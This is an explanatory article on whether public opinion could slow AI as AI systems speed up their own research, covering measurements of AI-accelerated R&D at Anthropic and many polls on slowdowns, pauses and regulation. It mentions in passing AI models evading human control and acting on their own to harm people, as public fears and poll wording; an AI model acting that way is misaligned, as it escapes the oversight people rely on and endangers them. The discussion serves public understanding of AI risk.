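# Public opinion as pressure to slow AI when its progress visibly speeds up

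## What would it mean for public opinion to slow AI?

Public opinion on the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) became a political subject in the 2020s, when polls in the United States and many other countries found majorities who thought AI was moving too fast or wanted governments to regulate it. Development has continued regardless. Whether such majorities could slow it depends on how firmly people hold these views and whether officials who heard them would have any way to act. In 2026, evidence appeared that AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. If that continues, AI may improve faster than voters and legislatures usually react, though the speed-up may also alarm people into reacting sooner.

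### How AI helps to build AI

A laboratory can make a better model by spending more on training compute, the processing power used to train it. Its researchers can also find methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Finding these methods takes labour, because someone has to think of an idea, write the code, run an experiment and read the results. Self-improvement, also called recursive self-improvement, means AI systems doing this research, so that progress in AI leads to further progress.

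The automation of AI development comes in degrees. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the stages inside that company. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later they let coding agents edit whole files. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Anthropic reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the last stage, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and wrote of that stage, "We are not there yet."

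Anthropic also reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Research output need not have grown as much, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), of the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

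An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which self-improvement makes AI capabilities rise far faster than before. The argument for expecting one is that better models supply more research labour, which produces better models. But ideas get harder to find, so each further gain needs more labour than the last. Progress accelerates if the labour grows faster than the difficulty, while the feedback fades if it grows more slowly.

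Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour AI would already need to be supplying if it had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Capability is roughly training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so the two growth rates add up. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires methods to contribute three. Allowing for other splits, Cotra assumes that progress in methods must speed up by a factor of two to three. Experiments need compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the present requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff have informally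 estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The post's "naive extrapolation" is that, if the acceleration compounds, it would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. Each step relies on a simple model with round exponents, and a bottleneck that nobody has yet encountered would make the extrapolation wrong.

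Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligence within twenty years was at least 80% likely. But he doubted that it would change the world suddenly, because AI needs access to the physical world and institutions take years to adopt technology and replace equipment. His objection is more about AI's effects outside the laboratory than about the speed of research inside it. If he is right, research could accelerate for some time while ordinary life changed little, and voters would see few signs of it.

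### What became visible in 2026, and to whom

Visible acceleration is a speed-up in AI progress that people outside the labs can notice through results, incidents or public measurements. Much of the 2026 evidence was only partly visible.

The most direct measurement came on 5 November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, which METR did for about eleven weeks. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access to their models.

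The estimate is loose. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and says the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Progress may also be slower on messier work than on well-specified tasks with clear answers.

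Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the public version see METR's conclusion but only the weaker part of its argument, so they have to rely on METR's reputation for the rest.

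Public measurements give weaker evidence of acceleration. In April, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to past scores and compared how well each predicted scores left out of the fit (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). Three of four capability metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, those that work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning is a better method, but the results don't show that AI discovered it. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with the Mythos model and no other change of pace, but the unreleased models rule out that reading. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

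On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold, which is met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend looks likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The declaration is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic has not published the evidence for it.

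Models may even have crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already done so, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner notes that, according to METR, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report imply a speed-up of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. If specialists with privileged access disagree over a few hundredths, a voter is unlikely to recognise the crossing without help.

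An ordinary voter learned of all this mostly through headlines. Local television sites carried the Associated Press story, including a San Diego station's site, where it ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to its summary line, Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The line gives no range and omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. The threshold declaration was harder to come across because it was in an amended stock-market filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

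Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November, before the strongest evidence was public. METR published two days later, and the threshold declaration came a week after the vote. Voters could already have known of Anthropic's June essay, or of the September call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down.

### Slowdown, pause, ban and regulation

A slowdown means developing advanced AI more slowly. A pause means stopping for a set time or until a condition is met, such as models passing a safety test. A ban prohibits development by law, with no provision for restarting. Regulation is much broader. It covers any rules for how companies build, test or sell AI, and many of those rules, such as labels on generated images or a duty to report accidents, would hardly affect the pace of research, so someone may want strict regulation without wanting a slowdown.

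Headlines blur the difference between calling for a pause and wanting the option of one. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, covered Anthropic's June essay under a headline announcing an AI giant's call for a global pause. But in the passage the article quotes, Anthropic writes that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and safety research could catch up. Someone could want that option and still oppose a pause today. Critics quoted in the article saw the essay as marketing, or as an attempt to turn regulation against competitors.

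Crossing its own warning threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to record its AI development more closely, do more security research, and systematically test whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise reads the October prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone and that its core business plan is to complete the loop of self-improvement before its rivals do.

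### How to read a poll about AI

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. A probability panel recruits people at random from the population, for instance by writing to addresses drawn from a postal list. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. This corrects only for differences they measure. People who answer online surveys for money may use AI more than others of the same age and education, which could bias polls about AI. Probability panels also have a weakness, because most people ignore the invitation to join.

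The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from sampling people at random. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250, such as young voters, it is about 6. The difference between two polls of 1,000 is more uncertain than either result alone, so a rise from 60% to 63% after some alarming news would be within the margin of error. Weighting usually widens these margins. Opt-in panels aren't random samples, so a margin published for one is valid only if weighting has made up for that.

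A poll's margin of error does not account for the wording of its questions. "Should AI companies slow down to make sure their products are safe?" is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawback to slowing down. A forced choice makes people pick between two stated policies, for example a slower pace with a risk of falling behind China and a faster one with a greater risk of accidents. The two formats can produce very different majorities from the same public. The sponsor matters because an advocacy group or an AI company that pays for a poll can choose the question and can leave disappointing results unpublished. The full questionnaire and the interview dates help readers judge a poll. The dates matter because a poll taken in October 2026 cannot measure reactions to news from November.

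Even a well-made poll can show how many people favour slowing AI without showing the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 voters favour a slowdown and 300 oppose it, but only 20 supporters and 15 opponents would change their vote over it. A candidate who backs the slowdown gains a net five votes, while a poll of opinion alone would suggest a margin of 400. Worry that many people share but few act or vote on is called diffuse concern, and politicians can often ignore it safely.

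### Four steps from opinion to a slower pace

For public opinion to slow AI through politics, four things have to hold in turn.

1. People want a slowdown. A wish for regulation, or a general unease about AI, does not establish this, and the wish has to survive once people hear what a slowdown would cost.

2. They care enough to vote on it, against prices, health care and whatever else is on their minds. Visible acceleration might raise the salience of AI even if it changed nobody's opinion.

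3. Officials notice, and change course because they expect to gain or lose votes. This is electoral pressure. It can work ahead of an election, which may prove important, since Americans next elect a Congress in November 2028 and Cotra's naive extrapolation runs out a year before that.

4. Officials have a means of slowing development. A town may hold a local veto, a legal power to stop a physical project such as a data centre, yet the developer can build elsewhere. National governments can do more, but they face rivals. Anthropic's June essay, in the passages that 龙 quotes, warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carries on in secret while the others pause may inherit the lead.

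## Do most Americans want AI slowed, and how firmly?

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

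Other pollsters got similar figures earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly" in a survey conducted 17–23 February, while 16% were not sure. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 6,594 people on opt-in web panels about the pace of AI, and 57% said it was too fast, 26% said it was right, 2% said it was too slow and 15% were not sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was too fast.

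The headline figures make these polls look closer than they are, because the polls count people without an opinion differently. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as unsure. When unsure respondents are excluded from the other two polls, the "too fast" share is 67% for Blue Rose and 75% for Pew, compared with 65% for AP-NORC. Some people who would have told Pew they were not sure may have told AP-NORC the pace was about right, which is an easy answer for someone who has not thought about it.

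The lowest figure comes from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, described in Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*. Half of those voters said AI was moving too fast, and they put AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was done for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat whose campaign for Congress had been a top target of the AI industry. The sponsor therefore had good reason to want a higher figure, and might also have preferred AI to rank higher.

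People can think AI is advancing too fast without supporting any particular policy. Worry about AI isn't always about its pace, either. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, feared that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me". Blue Rose's respondents were slightly more optimistic than pessimistic about AI's future development (44% to 41%), even though most of them thought it was advancing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, gives more direct evidence of support for a slowdown. It found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. The finding doesn't establish how much slower people want development to be or who they think should slow it.

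### Most of the rise in concern came by 2023

Pew has the longest American polling series on AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

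Pew's 2021 question opened with a sentence describing AI as programs designed to learn tasks that humans typically do. Pew dropped the sentence in 2022 and the result barely moved, so the change in wording probably made little difference. The 14-point jump came between two surveys, eight months apart, that used the same question. In those months millions of people first tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%.

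The title of Pew Research Center's chart, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), is accurate for the whole series but could mislead readers into thinking concern is still rising. On this measure, public concern stayed level between 2023 and 2026, while AI models improved enormously.

The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years did rise in Pew's surveys, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger may matter more than worry if it makes people more likely to act, but the Rutgers figures don't show whether it does.

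Gallup's trend differs from Pew's. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believe that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The sharp rise since 2025 therefore only returned the share to about its 2023 level. The two series need not conflict, because Pew asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks whether it does more harm than good. People can come to see more benefits in a technology without becoming any less uneasy about it.

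### Are the young or the old more worried?

Gallup's figures changed most among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, well above the national figure. Ortutay and Sanders also report that people under 30 were more worried than those aged 60 or over.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and asked whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks. The share who were more concerned rose steadily with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those 65 and over. Sampling error cannot account for the 32-point gap, even with only a few hundred people in each age group.

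Different questions could be part of the explanation, since an older voter might worry about AI's risks but have no view on its speed. But YouGov asked about speed, as AP-NORC did, and still found younger adults slightly more relaxed, with 28% of those under 45 calling the pace about right, against 18% of older people.

The results divide more clearly by how the pollsters recruited their respondents. The AI Policy Institute, YouGov and Blue Rose used opt-in panels, and all three found younger people more favourable to AI. In Blue Rose's survey, people aged 18 to 34 were more optimistic than pessimistic by 11 points, while those over 65 were more pessimistic by about 4. Pollsters who sampled at random found the reverse. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters drawn from a national voter file in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that those under 30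 were more inclined to go slowly than those aged 65 and over. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Gen Z as the generation most pessimistic about jobs.

The most detailed figures by age are in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,320 adults from a probability panel between 16 June and 19 July. Among those aged 18 to 29, 47% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. These groups had only 213 and 289 people, so with the centre's own allowance for weighting, the margin of error on the 17-point gap is about 11 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It was 21 points in the previous wave, in February and March.

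If opt-in panels do attract heavier users of AI, their young members would also tend to like AI more than other young people do. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected a negative impact, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The AI Policy Institute defends its method by noting that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar answers. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the comparison could not reveal a bias that both panels share.

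The random samples are therefore the better guide, and they suggest that young adults are more worried than older ones. But views on regulation differed little by age in the Annenberg survey, where 74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### The answer depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute's June survey offered the same voters, or at least the same kind of voters, three policies in pairs.

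*AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the exact wording of the policy options. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the makers of AI models would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using them to make bioweapons and to stop the models from evading human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research had proved such systems safe. This is in effect a legally enforced pause, since it would end once researchers had that proof.

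| Policies offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Voters favour a ban over no regulation by more than three to one (last row), but they prefer guardrails to a ban by the same ratio (the row above it). Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully quote a row that supports them. The two results are consistent, because a majority can rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last.

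The table also implies that at most 21% of voters rank the ban first, since anyone who did would choose it over guardrails. At least another 42% (63 − 21) chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. The ban therefore loses about two-thirds of its support when the alternative is guardrails instead of no regulation. The institute similarly concludes that people were rejecting a lack of regulation more than they were calling for a ban.

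A question about data centres showed the same effect. When people had to choose between allowing local data centres with no AI-specific rules and banning new ones, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the institute added guardrails to the first option and left the ban's wording unchanged, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow data centres.

But the guardrails option also has an advantage, because it includes a promise that models will not escape human control but no explanation of how anyone would ensure this. People who campaign for a pause generally do so because they believe nobody knows how to ensure it. If they are right, a law that seriously required it would itself stop development. A voter who picks guardrails over a ban wants both safety and progress, but the survey had no question about which they would choose if they could have only one.

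The institute also overstates how balanced its questions were. It says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of the three pairs in the table mentions slower innovation, lost medical advances or China. The description of no regulation gave the voters who chose guardrails or a ban no reason to prefer it. The institute also calls an 11-point difference over export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, but its own toplines show a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban over no regulation.

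The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, has an interest in these results. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the group's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for AI oversight, and the group has a sister organisation that lobbies for this. To its credit, it publishes every question in full, so outsiders can find such discrepancies.

### Polls on banning superintelligence

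On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

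The following week Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Few voters can have known much about a bill announced only days earlier, so they were reacting to the pollster's description. Whether that description included arguments against the bill affects how to read the result, and Common Dreams did not print it in full.

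Someone who opposes a bill in such a poll appears to be content with things as they are. The 68% who support the bill are therefore much more comparable to the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation than to the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails. If the bill's supporters behaved like the ban's supporters in the AI Policy Institute's survey, only about a third of them, or 23% of voters, would still prefer it to a law requiring safety standards. That figure is a rough illustration because the institute's ban covers every system stronger than today's, whereas the bill permanently prohibits only superintelligence, which voters may find easier to give up for good.

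The poll also combined two policies, a pause and a permanent ban, in one question, so a person could support the package while doubting one of them. The pause would end when the regulator's rules are ready, so someone whose first choice is safety standards could support the bill as a way to make Congress produce them. The result is therefore good evidence that most voters would accept strong action on AI when the alternative is nothing, but much weaker evidence that they want this particular law.

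An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has called for a pause since 2023, has a similar problem. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. If the same people answered both questions, close to four in ten, at a minimum, must have supported both. Someone could consistently want a pause followed by slow development, but the overlap suggests that many people use either answer to express the same wish for caution. Most also expected someone to build superhuman AI regardless.

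Some respondents agree with whatever statement they are given, out of politeness or to finish the survey with little effort. This agreement bias raises the percentages in some of these polls. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with three statements and gave no argument against any of them. One was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 82% agreed. Another combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it, so respondents could not accept the demand and reject the claim. It got 84% agreement. The third was for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 86% agreed.

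A pollster can measure agreement bias by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with anything, and a share *p* of the rest sincerely hold the view. Then *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* will agree with the statement, and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) with its opposite. The two add up to 1 + *a*, so the excess over 100% is the bias. The institute reports no such test for its statements. But if sincere opinion were evenly divided, 82% agreement would require *a* = 0.64, meaning that nearly two-thirds of respondents agree with anything they see, which is implausible. Agreement bias could easily turn 70% into 80%, but it probably did not create the majority.

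The condition in the statement is a bigger problem. Very few people would argue for building a machine that nobody can control. Even the head of an AI company racing to build superintelligence could agree with the statement while believing the company will control it. The 82% therefore includes people who would disagree completely about whether to stop today.

### How far support falls when slowing has a price

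Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would give China the lead in AI. Several pollsters have asked Americans about some version of this trade-off, and each time more people chose caution. The margin varied a good deal depending on how the poll described the trade-off.

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one. The headline has voters saying "go slow", but the option they chose was to be careful. Being careful doesn't have to mean falling behind, so the question stated the benefit of speed more clearly than the drawback of caution.

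Gallup asked explicitly about slower development in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness against China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 79% of Republicans. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant weaker rules. The wording slightly favours keeping the rules, because "maintaining" implies that they already exist and the other side wants to remove them. The question also includes data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI, and it mentions slower development without saying who might get ahead as a result.

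In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI regulation that could mean ceding America's lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still preferred the stricter rules. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, but by a smaller margin than other voters. In a survey the firm ran a year earlier, a majority supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also supported maintaining the American lead and slowing China's progress.

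In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on 2,000 members of RAND's American Life Panel, reports a similar result. These questions measure whether people would like the country to lead, but not whether they would give up that lead for something else.

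Few polls ask the same people the same question before and after they hear about China. An older survey by the America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, did. The share of voters who wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. That shift is larger than most events have caused in opinion on AI in recent years, but half of voters still preferred limits on AI development. In a real campaign, voters would hear the argument many times, from politicians they trust, and would also hear replies to it.

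Support is also lower when a poll presents arguments on both sides. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the three statements without a counterargument got between 82% and 86% support, while the eight proposals presented with a case for and a case against got between 55% and 71%. Shared international safety standards got the least support, with 55% in favour and 26% opposed, and the counterargument for that item warned that adversaries like China would keep developing AI without restrictions. The warning can't account for the whole difference, because the proposals also differ. Still, the gap of some 15 to 30 points between the two formats gives a rough idea of how much of the support in the larger majorities is weakly held.

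Researchers at the University of Maryland (2025) also presented arguments on both sides before asking for a judgement. Respondents were receptive to the claim that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties then supported all five congressional proposals for regulation they were asked about. Rutgers asked a shorter two-sided question in August 2026 and found that 59% thought AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

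The risk of losing the lead in AI may also matter less to Americans because many do not believe their country has it. In a survey of 22–28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. This held for men (31% to 18%), women (41% to 7%) and both parties. But people who think the country is behind might instead want it to speed up.

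None of these questions mentions slower medical progress as a consequence of caution, which people might find harder to accept. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. More people expected harm than good in the other 12, including privacy, jobs and the economy. People who expect little from AI would lose little if it were delayed. But if patients and doctors began to credit AI with cures, it would be easier to see whom a slowdown would hurt, and current polls would be a poor guide to how people would react.

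### How settled these opinions are

People often give pollsters an opinion on something they have barely considered. They form an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and may give a different one next time. A majority made up of such answers is a weak basis for any policy that opponents will argue against.

Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. The correlation between their two answers would be 1 if everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if they had answered at random. It was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby, so many individuals clearly changed their answer within four months. But opinions on AI's impact were about as steady as people's reports of how often they had recently used AI, for which the correlation was 0.66. Some of the movement in reported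 use must reflect real changes, and some comes from the imprecision of any single survey question.

Overall shares can also stay steady while individuals change their minds, because shifts towards concern and away from it can cancel out. Between the two waves, the share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were within the margin of error.

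The best reason to believe that Americans generally prefer caution is that polls sponsored by groups with opposite interests keep finding it. Three of the sponsors have reasons to want that result. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute want stricter oversight, and the Human Artistry Campaign, which paid for the poll described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), is a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear for their livelihoods. But the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to promote American competitiveness, and the America's New Majority Project, which was testing the argument for speed, also found that more people wanted rules or limits than wanted to go as fast as possible. Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, has found the same more than once. In its May 2026 poll, 40% of voters considered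 it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% considered it very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

Opinion has moved fastest on data centres, a visible part of AI. Between the two Annenberg waves, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* contrasts this rise with broader views of AI, which stayed stable. People who took part in both waves shifted by about as much as the full samples did, so a change in who answered cannot explain the rise. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%.

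## Do people in other countries want the same?

Majorities in nearly every country surveyed want rules for AI. It is much less clear whether they want AI to develop more slowly, because the large international surveys mostly cover feelings, benefits and regulation. The evidence from Britain is more direct, although a campaign group commissioned the main poll there.

### Hope varies between regions more than worry

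Every year, the market research company Ipsos asks people whether products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. The 2026 survey covered 32 countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) concludes that attitudes depend on where people live, and that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited. The New Zealand edition (Ipsos, 2026) gives the regional averages.

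| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

North America was the only region that stood out for nervousness. Europeans were no more nervous than people in the Asia-Pacific region, though they were much less excited. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds similar pessimism in other English-speaking countries, including Canada, Australia and Britain. The Asia-Pacific figures for excitement and nervousness add up to 116%, so on average at least 16% of people there must have been both.

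A larger study also found that worry about AI varies little between advanced and emerging economies. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. A University of Melbourne team carried out the work independently, with some funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned about AI's risks. But half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones.

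Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *How People Around the World View AI*, has the best sampling of the three. It covers 25 countries, and outside the United States Pew interviewed 28,333 adults, by phone or face to face in every country but Australia. Pew asked the same question about concern and excitement as in its American polls. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country, so much of the excitement Ipsos records probably comes from people who are also worried.

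Brazil doesn't fit the regional pattern. About half of Brazilians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, as many as in Italy, Greece or the United States, while only 16% of South Koreans did. Pew interviewed Brazilians in person, whereas Ipsos relies largely on online panels, which miss people with little or no internet access. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* shows that people who use the internet less and people with less education are more likely to be mainly concerned. Online surveys should therefore overstate a country's enthusiasm for AI, especially where many people are offline. In the Melbourne data, the share of Brazilians who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% in 2022 to 44% in 2024.

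The wider trend is harder to establish. The Melbourne team found that this share fell in 15 of the 17 countries it had surveyed in both years. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using Ipsos data, reports increases on a similar question in many countries between 2022 and 2025. In Ipsos's 2026 results, people in 17 of 28 countries were then less likely than a year earlier to see more benefits than drawbacks.

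Older adults were more concerned about AI than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, but random-sample polls of Americans in late 2025 and 2026 found more worry among younger adults.

### Support for regulation is not support for a slowdown

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of people agreed that AI regulation was needed and 17% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 86% in Finland to 48% in India, and was 57% in the United Arab Emirates.

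These figures are weak evidence of opinion on frontier development because the team asked each respondent about only one of four subjects, assigned at random: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The 70% therefore includes many people who were thinking about software that diagnoses patients or sorts job applications.

Only 43% of respondents thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. But 83% did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, which means many answered without knowing what the rules were.

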